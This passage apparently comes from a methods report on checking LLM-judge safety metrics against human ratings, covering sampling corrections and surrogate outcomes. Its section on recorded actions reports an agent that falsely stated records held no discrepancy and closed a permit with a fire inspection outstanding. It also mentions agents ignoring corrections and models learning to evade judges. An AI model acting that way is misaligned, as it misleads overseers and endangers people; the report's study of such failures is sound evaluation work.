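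Reading the replies with the largest gaps between the judge's scores and human ratings can reveal groups that nobody thought of. Han and colleagues found that their judge gave lower scores to interpretations that went beyond a speaker's literal words. When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5 on average, while the judge's faithfulness score was equivalent to 2. In other cases, the judge gave full marks to an interpretation that stayed on the speaker's topic but that people considered weak. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores and the human ratings reflected different standards. Their examples support this, but the examples are the most extreme of 60 cases, so a developer should check such a pattern on fresh replies.

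Gaps between automated and human scores are especially important when they depend on which model wrote the reply, because they can then change a ranking. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people who had not seen the LLM judge's scores rated a sample of texts that participants had written with GPT or Claude models. The judge scored the GPT texts 0.33 points higher than the people did, and the Claude texts 0.15 points higher. The difference between those gaps was not significant (*p* = 0.07), but a result that close to the usual threshold is not evidence that the gap is the same for both model families.

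The opposite mistake is to test so many groups that one shows a gap by chance. To avoid being misled, a developer can search for groups in half of the data and test them on the other half.

### Minimal edits as a third method

Another LLM judge is a weak choice of third method, because LLM judges make many of the same errors. On three datasets in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), even the combined scores of a set of judges left 55% to almost 100% of the variance in human ratings unexplained, though some of that variance must be noise.

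Minimal edits, in which the researcher changes one thing in an output and compares the scores before and after, provide more independent evidence. A valid judge's score should change when the edit alters what the judge is meant to measure and stay the same otherwise. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, which added apologies to answers, checked only whether scores stayed the same when they should, so a judge could pass it by giving every answer the same score.

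Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested both. Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, rather than harm. One LLM edited the sentences, and a second checked that the facts were unchanged. Three people who did not know which sentence in each pair was the original then decided whether either claimed too much. The researchers kept 246 edits that people agreed had inflated the claim and 96 that had changed only its form. Seven LLM judges from other model families scored the sentences. For each judge, the researchers chose a cut-off at which at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same when only the form changed.

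On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits to form but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that inflated the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of these inflating edits. A study that tested only whether edits to form changed the verdict would have rated all seven judges highly.

The judges also responded more often to edits that widened a claim's scope, such as changing "some" to "all" (38.3%), than to edits that strengthened it, such as deleting "may" (26.2%). The difference was 12.1 percentage points, with an interval from 5 to 19, and it had the same sign for all seven judges, although for one it was only 0.3 points. Scope and strength therefore behave like two components of overclaiming that the judges weight unequally.

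The study may understate how much the judges detected, because a judge can lower its score without crossing the cut-off. It may also overstate how consistent their scores were when only the form changed, because the researchers had to drop both kinds of edit that made sentences longer. People could not agree whether the extra words changed the claim. The 94.5% therefore doesn't cover length bias, one of the best-known biases of LLM judges.

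A safety team could apply the method to dangerous answers. Deleting an essential quantity from working instructions lowers their usability without changing compliance. In the invented example, an edit that lowers usability by one standard deviation reduces the human rating by 0.7 and the metric by only 0.1. Adding a sentence of refusal above the original instructions lowers compliance without changing usability. If it lowers compliance by one standard deviation, the human rating falls by 0.3 and the metric by 0.8. Edits can reveal how much weight the human rating and the metric each give to compliance and usability, even when the two almost always occur together in real replies. An expert has to confirm that each edit had the intended effect, since a skilled reader might be able to supply the missing quantity.

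### Recorded actions as a third method

A program can record the actions an AI system takes through software tools. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLM agents on 1,072 simulated office tasks in which another LLM pressed them to overstep their authority. In one task, an agent had to review the paperwork for a building permit. According to the summary, the building had passed every inspection, but the records showed that a fire-safety inspection was still outstanding. One agent looked up the records, claimed that they contained no discrepancy, and closed the permit.

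The simulator logged every call to a tool that the scenario's designers had defined as unsafe, such as the one that closed the permit. Four LLM judges read the full record of each episode and labelled it safe or unsafe. The log matched each judge's labels on about 81% to 85% of episodes, while most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85%. The judges labelled roughly half of the episodes unsafe, so chance alone would produce only about 50% agreement.

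The remaining disagreements varied with the type of scenario. In scenarios about pursuing the wrong goal, the log usually recorded more unsafe episodes than the judges did. Jia and colleagues suggest that agents in these scenarios may call a dangerous tool while making decisions that look harmless. In scenarios about human oversight, the judges usually found more unsafe episodes. An agent can ignore a correction or leave no audit trail without calling any forbidden tool. The log and the judges therefore seem to capture partly different components of harm, and it would be a mistake to treat every mismatch with the log as a judge error.

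The gap also depended on the agent. The log's rate of unsafe episodes was often slightly higher than the judges' rate for the safest agents and tended to be lower for the riskiest, so the log alone makes the agents look somewhat more alike than the judges' verdicts do.

Human labels can help interpret these mismatches. Four people, working in pairs, labelled 160 episodes without seeing the verdict of the main judge, GPT-5.4. Individual labels matched the judge's on 78% of episodes, about as often as the two members of a pair agreed with each other (80%). Where both members agreed, the judge matched them on 109 of 128 episodes (85%). Comparing these labels with the log, separately for each type of risk, would show whether people agree with the judge when no forbidden call occurred.

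The log and the judges are less independent than they appear. The judges saw the tool results and warning flags that the simulator produced, so a flagged call may have prompted an "unsafe" verdict. GPT-5.4 also helped write the scenarios and build the tools. Removing the flags from the record before the judges read it would make the comparison cleaner.

### Shared cues and the choice of components

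All five checks can miss an error that the metric shares with the human raters. For example, if both give higher scores to fluent responses, the regression will count fluency as real usability.

Human labels can be easy to predict from surface features. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a dataset's labels favoured, using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, where guessing would match 50%. They matched between 54.7% and 62.4% of the labels in three other datasets, where the labels came from how the pairs were constructed. Better answers may be longer, so the result does not prove that the voters were biased. But an LLM judge that agreed with two-thirds of those votes might be responding only to surface features.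 Developers can run such a program on their own human ratings and report its accuracy beside the judge's.

Researchers choose which components of harm to include, and leaving one out can distort the weights of the others. Suppose compliance and the severity of the possible injury each raise human harm ratings with a weight of 0.3. Suppose also that models comply less often with the most severe requests, so that compliance and severity correlate at −0.5. If usability is unrelated to both, a regression that omits severity will estimate compliance's weight at 0.15 instead of 0.3.

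More than one set of components may fit the same data. Chen and colleagues' division into scope and strength accounted for 40% of the variation in how often judges noticed different types of edit. Another grouping, which they tried after seeing the results, accounted for 50%. Seven types of edit are too few to determine which grouping is better.

The data also cannot determine whether an answer that complies with an attacker's request but is unusable counts as harmful. A developer measuring how willing a model is to help an attacker has reason to count it, while one measuring how much the attacker would gain should treat it as a false alarm.

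## How can a small set of human ratings correct a large set of automated scores?

If checks show that an automated metric and human raters respond to the same component of harm, but the metric is biased (for example, it flags too many outputs), a developer can still use it to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs. People rate a small random sample of the outputs, and the developer uses the metric's errors on that sample to correct its average over the rest. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023, but it resembles much older methods from survey sampling.

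### The estimator

Let *n* randomly chosen outputs have both a human rating *H* and an automated score *M*, and let *N* other outputs have only the automated score. The estimate of the average human rating is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{H}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{M}_N - \bar{M}_n\right)$$

The first term is the average human rating in the labelled sample. The bracket compares the metric's average on the unlabelled outputs with its average on the labelled ones, to show whether the labelled sample is unusual. If an LLM judge flags 14% of the labelled outputs but 12% of the others, the sample probably contains too many harmful outputs by chance, so the formula adjusts the human average downward.

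The weight λ sets the size of that adjustment. When λ is 0, the formula does not use the metric. When λ is 1, it equals the metric's average on the unlabelled outputs plus the average difference in the labelled sample, where each difference is the human rating minus the automated score.

The metric's bias cancels because it affects both averages in the bracket equally. Over many random samples, the bracket averages zero, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. A poor metric makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

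Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the weight that gives the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(H, M)}{(1 + n/N)\,\sigma_M^2}$$

Here σ²_M is the variance of the automated scores. Apart from the small adjustment for *n*/*N*, this is the slope of a regression of human ratings on automated scores.

### An invented example

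An automated judge flags 12% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate random sample of 400 outputs, the judge flags 48 and human raters flag 32. Both flag 28 of the same outputs, so the judge raises 20 false alarms and misses 4 harmful outputs.

With a weight of 1, the estimate is 12% plus the average gap of (32 − 48)/400, or −4 points, which gives 8%. Other weights give the same estimate here because the judge happens to flag exactly 12% of both sets, but the estimate's precision depends on the weight.

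| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | 0.32 | 11.4% to 12.6% |
| Human labels alone (λ = 0) | 8% | 1.36 | 5.3% to 10.7% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 8% | 1.25 | 5.5% to 10.5% |
| Both, λ = 0.55 | 8% | 1.00 | 6.0% to 10.0% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value. To match the precision of the last row with human labels alone, the developer would need about 730 of them, which is the effective sample size. Using the judge's scores therefore saved the developer from collecting about 330 human labels.

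The best weight is near 0.55 because a flag from this judge is only moderately informative. People rate 58% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the cleared ones as harmful, a difference of 57 percentage points. Each extra flagged output in the sample therefore adds, on average, about 0.57 harmful outputs, and the adjustment for *n*/*N* lowers that to 0.55. A weight of 1 overcorrects because it would be right only if each extra flag meant one extra harmful output.

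### Why the gain depends on the correlation

If *r* is the correlation between the automated scores and the human ratings, then with the best weight the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{N}{n + N}\,r^2}$$

In the example, *r* is 0.69. The metric can account for at most *r*² of the variance in human ratings, and only more human labels can reduce the uncertainty from the rest. Even with unlimited automated scores, 400 labels would give only as much precision as about 440 labels alone if *r* were 0.3, 533 if it were 0.5, and 2,100 if it were 0.9. Scoring every output 20 points too high does not reduce this benefit, because the correction removes a constant error completely. An unbiased but noisy judge does little to reduce the number of human labels needed.

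Noise in the human ratings also limits the gain. If one rater's labels have a reliability of 0.5, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and those labels (*r*²) can't exceed 0.5 unless the judge shares the rater's errors. Under that limit, even an excellent judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source library for these methods, and tests it on R-Judge, a safety benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts labelled each conversation according to whether the agent's behaviour was risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, rated about 65.5% of the conversations risky, compared with the experts' 52.5%, and its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the overall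 rate from those 100 and the judge's verdicts. The estimates were as precise as those from about 143 expert labels alone, close to the 140 that the formula predicts.

The number of unlabelled outputs matters too. In one of GLIDE's simulations, with a correlation of 0.9, 500 labels combined with 1,000 unlabelled outputs were worth about 1,100 labels. With unlimited unlabelled outputs, they would have been worth about 2,600.

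Automated scores often save fewer human labels when a developer wants to know which of two models is better. Gao and colleagues studied this for machine translation, where human ratings of many systems already exist. For each input, they took the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between their automated scores. The share of human labels a metric saves is roughly the squared correlation between those differences. On four of their six datasets, the best of 30 or so metrics would save 9.3% to 18.6% of the labels. BLEU, an old measure of word overlap, would save 0.3% to 1.4%. Most metrics tracked the quality of one system's translations better than the difference in quality between two systems.

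A developer comparing two models should still give both the same prompts. In the translation data, using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Safety judges may do better or worse than translation metrics, but a developer can use a few dozen labelled pairs to estimate the saving before paying for more.

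### Random sampling

The correction assumes that the metric's errors on the labelled outputs are typical of its errors on the rest. Verification bias violates this assumption. If people in the invented example had labelled only the 48 flagged outputs, the average gap between human and judge would be −20/48, or −42 points, and adding that to 12% would give a harm rate of −30%. Most biased samples produce wrong but plausible answers, so nobody notices. Outputs that users complained about, or that two judges disagreed on, can help a developer find errors, but they can't be treated as a random sample.

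The labels should also cover many prompts. If the 400 outputs came from 40 prompts, ten from each, and harmfulness correlated at 0.3 among outputs from the same prompt, the human labels would carry about as much information as 108 independent ones. The usual standard error would be far too small. Choosing prompts at random and labelling one output from each avoids the problem.

### Using the scores to choose the sample

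Random sampling can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the outputs into groups, called strata, takes a random sample from each, and weights each group's average by its share of all outputs.

In the invented example, the developer could split the outputs into two strata, 1,200 flagged and 8,800 cleared, and label 48 from the first and 352 from the second. If people again found 58% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the cleared ones harmful, the weighted human average would have a standard error of 0.99 points. That is as good as prediction-powered inference with the best weight, and it needs no correction formula. A yes-or-no judge gives every output in a stratum the same score, so once the sample has the right mix of flagged and cleared outputs, the scores can't reduce the error any further.

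Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same in real data with graded scores. They used three datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers, and human checks of whether the answers of 19 question-answering systems were supported by their cited evidence. They gave each method human labels only for the outputs it selected, usually a quarter of the total. The simplest method sorted the outputs into ten bins by automated score, selected the same fraction of each bin for labelling, and averaged the human labels. On the preference data, the squared error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as large without the bins.

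When the human labels were sampled without bins, correcting their average with automated scores cut the squared error on the preference data by 5% to 38%. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, cut the squared error by only 1% to 5% across all the datasets. In practice a developer has to estimate the weights, and fitting a separate weight in each bin increased the error on the preference data by 3% to 9%. Better sampling may therefore provide much of the benefit that people attribute to the correction. If a developer already has labels drawn without bins, the correction is still worth using.

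Strata can also be based on subject matter, since a judge may be reliable on weapons but poor on manipulation. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) handles such differences by giving each stratum its own weight λ. When Martinon and colleagues split the R-Judge conversations into five fields of use, such as finance and programming, the effective sample size of their 100 labels rose from 143 to 157.

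More labels should go where human ratings vary most. In the invented example, flagged outputs are a mixture of harmful and harmless, while nearly all cleared ones are harmless. Labelling 155 flagged and 245 cleared outputs would reduce the standard error to 0.76 points, which would take nearly 1,270 labels with a simple random sample. The developer must weight the two groups by their shares of all outputs. The plain average of these labels would be 23%, which is too high because flagged outputs are overrepresented.

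Rating too many flagged outputs and too few cleared ones can make the estimate worse. With 380 flagged and only 20 cleared outputs, the standard error would be 2.1 points, higher than for a simple random sample. The developer would also have an 80% chance of finding no harm among the 20 and wrongly concluding that the judge misses nothing. Liu and colleagues saw similar failures when they used the judge's confidence to allocate labels. The squared error fell by 49.5% for one system but rose by 71.7% for another. In the second case, the scores in the top bin were almost all near 1, so the method cut that bin from 25 labels to 5, but people rejected 23% of the answers in it.

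Active sampling selects outputs individually, and those the judge is unsure about are more likely to be sent for human labeling. If an output with a one-in-ten chance of selection is chosen, it counts as ten outputs in the average. This made the 100 R-Judge labels as useful as 148, slightly fewer than with stratification. One active method that Liu and colleagues tested did better than the same method with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it did better than the simple ten-bin method for only 4. It also used more labels than planned in about 48% of runs.

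Some evaluators use earlier human labels to choose what to label next. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) show how to do this when ranking models from pairwise votes. Their method records the probability of each choice and weights the votes accordingly. In simulations, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that, unless the judge is perfect, the results stay valid only if some random sampling continues.

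If earlier labels influence which items are labeled next, ignoring that influence can make the results look too certain. Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to decide how many more to collect in each bin, then pooled both rounds in the usual way. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

A sampling plan can estimate each system's harm rate more accurately but be worse at picking the best system. With 250 labels per system, allocating labels by the judge's confidence reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it picked the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. A developer who needs a ranking should test how well the plan ranks systems.

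A sensible start for most safety teams is to divide outputs into a few strata by judge score and have people label the same share of each. Teams can shift labels towards the mixed strata, but only when earlier human ratings show which strata are mixed.

### Rare harms and small samples

If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. In that case, all the human labels are zero, so the best weight is zero, and the formula returns a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling 400 harmless outputs never produces a harmful one. An exact calculation for proportions better reflects the uncertainty, showing that the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.

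Strata help with false alarms but much less with misses. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the judge flags 200, including 9 of the 10. People can read all 200 and find the 9. If they then label a random 200 of the 9,800 cleared outputs, they will almost certainly find no harmful ones, and up to about 145 could remain. The developer knows that at least 0.09% of all outputs are harmful but can't rule out 1.5%. Labelling more of the outputs that scored just below the judge's cut-off, or that a different kind of metric flagged, may reveal the harmful output the judge missed. People still have to label a random sample of the remaining outputs, or the upper limit won't cover them.

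Small samples make statistical tests less reliable even when harm is common, because the developer has to estimate both the weight and the variance from the same few labels. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 labels, a standard test meant to have a 5% false positive rate wrongly declared one system better up to 12.3% of the time. A permutation test, which compares the actual result with results from randomly flipping the signs of the differences, kept the rate close to 5%.

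Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels per stratum for ordinary confidence intervals, and bootstrap methods below that. Fifty is too few for rare harms. If 1% of outputs are harmful, 50 labeled outputs would include a harmful one less than half the time. Using many strata can also leave too few labels in each. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, dividing each of four task groups into ten bins left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each, and using five bins per group gave a smaller error.

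### What the correction removes

The method estimates the average rating that people would give if they rated everything. It treats any difference between the metric and the raters as the metric's error.

Suppose that 12 of the 20 apparent false alarms in the invented example contain subtle manipulation that the judge caught and the raters missed. The true rate in the labelled sample is then 44 out of 400, or 11%. The corrected estimate is still 8%, and its interval of 6% to 10% excludes the true rate. The judge's original estimate of 12% was closer. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Martinon and colleagues similarly warn that a valid confidence interval for a poorly chosen measure provides little information about the underlying harm.

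An easy precaution is to have an expert read the outputs on which the judge and the raters disagree. The example has only 24 of these, and finding 12 cases of manipulation among them would show that the raters were unsuitable for this component. The expert should also read some outputs on which the judge and the raters agree, since both may have missed the same thing.

The correction also applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which flagged outputs are harmless, so a filter based on the judge would make as many mistakes as before.

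### When to draw a new human sample

A correction measured on one model can be badly wrong for the next. Suppose the judge flags 6% of a new model's outputs. Subtracting the old gap of 4 points gives a harm rate of 2%. Assuming that 58% of flagged outputs and 1% of cleared ones are harmful, as before, gives 4.6%. Assuming that the judge still flags 88% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones gives 0.7%. All three estimates use the same old labels, and only human ratings of the new model's outputs can show which is closest.

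A new prompt set, language or type of jailbreak also requires a new sample of human ratings, because each can change the automated judge's errors. If only the mix of known prompt types has changed, the developer may be able to keep the old labels and reweight the strata, as long as the model is the same and each stratum has enough labels. If the raters' instructions change, the human average measures something different, so people would have to rate the outputs again.

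A new version of the judge usually needs no new human labels. The developer can run it on both the labelled and unlabelled outputs, then recalculate the correction. The old labels become unsuitable if someone used them to train the new judge or refine its instructions, because the judge will then make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on the rest. A judge tuned until it matched all 400 labels would appear to need no correction, however biased it was on the other outputs.

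Fisch and colleagues note that automated judges can become much less accurate when developers train models to score well on them. A model may learn to produce whatever the judge overlooks, so the judge flags a smaller share of outputs while missing a larger share of the harmful ones. A developer who uses a judge's scores in training should therefore draw a new random sample for human rating after each round, including outputs that the judge cleared.

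## What should be done when the two measures capture different components?

A small set of human ratings can correct an automated metric only if both measure the same component of harm. If the metric measures compliance with dangerous requests and people rate how usable the answers are, adjusting the metric to match the ratings replaces a measure of compliance with a measure of usability. The developer then has two valid scores that disagree, and must decide whether to keep them separate, combine them, or use one as a proxy for the other.

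### When a low correlation counts against a metric

Researchers who design questionnaires distinguish two ways a construct can relate to its indicators, the scores that measure it. In a reflective model, the construct is the common cause of its indicators. Depression makes people sleep badly and lose interest, so answers to a depression questionnaire tend to rise and fall together. In a formative model, the indicators add up to the construct. A general health questionnaire may ask about mobility, pain and anxiety. Someone with a broken leg can't walk but may not be anxious, and both answers count towards their overall health. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* illustrates the two models with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and the EQ-5D, a general health questionnaire.

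In the reflective model, each indicator *x* is a weight times the construct *η*, plus error:

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i$$

If the construct and the indicators each have a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is λ₁λ₂, the product of their weights on the construct. Two indicators with weights of 0.8 must therefore correlate at 0.64. If two indicators don't correlate at all, at least one has a weight of zero and doesn't measure the construct.

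In the formative model, the equation runs the other way:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \zeta$$

Here *ζ* is everything else that contributes to the construct. The equation allows any correlation between the indicators, so a correlation of zero is not evidence against either of them. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, explains that researchers should instead check whether the indicators cover the whole construct and whether each one contributes to it.

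Compliance and usability are separate components of the harm a dangerous answer can do, so a low correlation between them is no reason to distrust either score. But a low correlation between an LLM judge's usability score and a chemist's usability rating is a reason for distrust, because both should reflect how usable the same answers are.

Without that second check, any developer with a bad metric could claim that it captures a different component. To prevent this, the developer should name the component before seeing the results and compare the metric with a human measure of that component. Kruasom also warns against inferring the type of construct from the correlations. Two scores may correlate strongly only because they share a method, and this doesn't make them interchangeable. Developers commonly refine a questionnaire by dropping the indicator that correlates least with the others,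 but doing so here may leave a component of the harm out of the score.

Formative measurement is controversial. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) call their defence of it, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, a minority report. Estimating the weights γ is also difficult in practice, because it requires data on something the construct affects, such as injuries, as well as the indicators. Safety teams rarely have such data, so they usually set the weights by judging how much each component matters.

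### Keeping the components separate

The easiest response is to rename the metric for what it measures. For example, a developer can report the result of a keyword search for refusals as a non-refusal rate, and the result of a moderation classifier as a rate of abusive wording. This works only if the developer knows what the metric measures and someone has a use for that measurement. It fails if nobody measures the other components, because readers will keep treating the only available number as a measure of safety.

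A profile reports every component side by side, which keeps information that a single score would lose. For example, when Chen and colleagues studied overclaiming in scientific sentences, they found that pressure to be accurate moved the scope and the strength of claims in opposite directions, which a combined score would have hidden. But a developer with a profile must still decide what to do when one system is better on one component and worse on another. Readers may then each weigh the components differently without saying so.

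One way to reach a decision is to require every component to pass a limit. This suits harms that should not be traded against each other, because a very low rate of abuse cannot make up for a high rate of dangerous answers. However, a system just inside every limit passes, while a system that misses one limit fails even if it is far better on every other component. Random error also makes false failures more common as components are added. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one.

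### Multiplying components

Multiplying the measures makes sense when harm requires every component. Suppose one model complies with 40% of dangerous requests and 20% of those answers would work. A second model complies with 15%, and 70% of its answers would work. The products are 8% and 10.5%, so the second model gives more working answers even though it complies less often.

These products have a clear meaning because both components are proportions with a true zero. If an expert instead rated usability from 1 to 5, and the same two models averaged 1.8 and 3.8, the products would be 0.72 and 0.57. The order would reverse, making the first model look worse, only because the scale starts at 1. StrongREJECT, which multiplies non-refusal by answer quality, avoids this by rescaling its ratings to start at 0.

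Developers should also multiply the two scores for each reply before averaging. Suppose half of a model's replies comply but are useless, and the other half refuse but include working details. Average compliance and average usability are both 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Multiplying the scores for each reply first gives 0%, which is correct because no reply both complies and is usable.

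Multiplying the two components can also hide harm that requires only one of them. For example, trying to manipulate someone may be wrong even when it fails, but a model that constantly tries and never succeeds would score zero if its rate of manipulative remarks were multiplied by their effect.

### Weighting components

A weighted sum suits harms that do damage separately. It assumes that we know how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another. In an invented example, System A gives 2 dangerous answers and 30 abusive ones in 1,000 conversations, while System B gives 5 dangerous answers and 12 abusive ones. The table shows each system's total harm, with one abusive answer as the unit.

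| Abusive replies equal to one dangerous answer | System A | System B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 22 | B |
| 6 | 42 | 42 | Neither |
| 20 | 70 | 112 | A |

System B is safer if a dangerous answer is less than six times as bad as an abusive reply, and System A is safer if it is more than that. The measurements are the same in every row, so better measurement can't show which ranking is right.

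A large weight on a rare harm also makes the total imprecise. With a weight of 20, the difference between the systems is 42 units, but its standard error is about 53 because the difference depends mostly on seven dangerous answers. The developer would need about 6,000 conversations with each system to be reasonably sure which is safer.

Experts can help choose a weight by estimating how many injuries each kind of reply is likely to cause. They have no special authority on how many insults are as bad as one injury, particularly when the insults and the injury happen to different people. The developer shouldn't decide this alone either, since it gains from a weight that favours its own system. For a score that informs public decisions, a regulator or another accountable body should set the weights after hearing from the people at risk and before anyone sees the results. A developer comparing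 its own drafts can choose provisional weights, as long as it publishes them. It should also publish the break-even point, which is 6 in this example. People who disagree about whether the weight should be 10 or 50 would still agree that System A is safer, because both weights are above 6.

Some systems combine weights with limits. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) built a simulated clinic in which LLM agents assess a patient's risks before surgery. An LLM judge compares the anaesthetist agent's assessment with those of specialist agents and scores it out of 100. Coverage of what the specialists raised is worth 30 points, critical risks such as dangerously high potassium are worth another 30, and three other measures share the remaining 40.

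Missing one critical risk limits that component to 12 of its 30 points. An assessment that did perfectly on everything else would still get 82, a "medium" grade, so a second rule caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a human. Even this rule fails if both agents overlook the same risk. The researchers' example is bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs permanently vulnerable to the high oxygen levels of an anaesthetic. If both agents miss the bleomycin in the records, they score highly for agreeing and no cap applies. Clegg and colleagues conclude that whoever sets the weights should justify them by the risk to the patient and show that a good score on one measure can't hide a failure on a more important one.

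### Using the metric as a surrogate

A developer may care mainly about an outcome that takes a long time to observe, such as whether people come to harm, and use a quicker metric in its place. Medical researchers call such a metric a surrogate. For example, a cancer trial may record whether tumours shrink because waiting to see how long patients live would take years.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict standard for surrogates, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe as the first formal statistical approach to the problem. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, then

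$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

The criterion requires that once we know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help us predict their outcome. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to make fewer manipulative remarks. For the criterion to hold, users of the old and new versions must be equally likely to make a harmful choice when their conversations contain the same number of these remarks. The criterion fails if the new version also flatters people in ways the metric doesn't count.

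*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. Even meeting it doesn't prove causation. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the standard ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For instance, lonely users might draw more manipulative remarks from a chatbot and also be easier to influence.

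Relying on a surrogate that fails can cause harm. Regulators once approved a drug for irregular heartbeats because it made them less frequent, and patients with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

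The same could happen with the retrained chatbot. These figures are invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with manipulative remarks | 30% | 10% |
| Harmful choices, with such remarks | 20% | 25% |
| Harmful choices, without them | 10% | 15% |
| Harmful choices overall | 13% | 16% |

With both versions of the chatbot, people are more likely to make a harmful choice after manipulative remarks. The retraining improved the metric by removing two-thirds of those remarks, but it also made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, so people followed more of its bad advice and the outcome got worse.

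The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has described three ways the paradox can arise. The treatment may affect the outcome by another route, as in this example. The surrogate and the outcome may share a cause, so changing the surrogate has no benefit to offset the treatment's side effects. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate for people whose outcomes don't depend on it, while worsening it for people whose outcomes do. For example, a chatbot might stop pressuring the many users who would have ignored the pressure and start pressuring the few who would give in.

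### Validation across many interventions

A more practical test is to collect many interventions, measure how much each one changed the surrogate and the outcome, and see whether the first change predicts the second. Medical researchers call this trial-level validation, and they have used it to accept some surrogates and reject others. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, the time patients survive without a relapse is a good surrogate for overall survival in colon cancer treated with drugs after surgery. Tumour shrinkage is not an acceptable surrogate for overall survival in most advanced solid tumours.

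Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the same idea to AI products. He proves that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criterion within every intervention and still fail to predict which interventions will help. This would happen if, for example, the surrogate were associated with better outcomes in half of the interventions and worse outcomes in the other half. Changes in the surrogate can also match changes in the outcome for every intervention even though Prentice's criterion fails. Agreement between an LLM judge and human raters on individual replies doesn't establish either kind of validity.

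His worked example is an invented customer-support chatbot. The quick metric is the share of replies judged correct, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays solved for a week without help from a person. Across past changes to the chatbot, the true effects on the two have a squared correlation of 0.6. Because the effects are measured with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the observed squared correlation would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. A developer has to allow for this measurement noise before rejecting the quick metric.

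Even a squared correlation of 0.6 leaves a lot of doubt about whether any one change improves the outcome. By the paper's formulas, a change that raises the metric by one percentage point has a 33% chance of not improving the outcome, compared with 43% for an untested change. For that risk to fall to 5%, the metric would have to rise by about 3.8 points, which about 7% of changes would achieve. Weir and Taylor describe a similar figure in medicine, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in a surrogate that justifies expecting the outcome to improve.

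Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of a media company's headline experiments. The metric predicted the outcome so weakly that his rule would have sent all of them to a full experiment. Headline testing is very different from safety evaluation, but the result shows that measuring both effects precisely doesn't guarantee a useful surrogate.

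### The data a safety surrogate would need

To validate a surrogate for manipulation, a developer would need to test many changes to a chatbot, such as new safety training, instructions or filters. For each one, it would need to measure the change in the metric and, through a randomised experiment, the effect on people. The changes tested would have to resemble the ones the developer wants to judge later, because a relationship learned from small edits to a chatbot's instructions may not hold for a new model.

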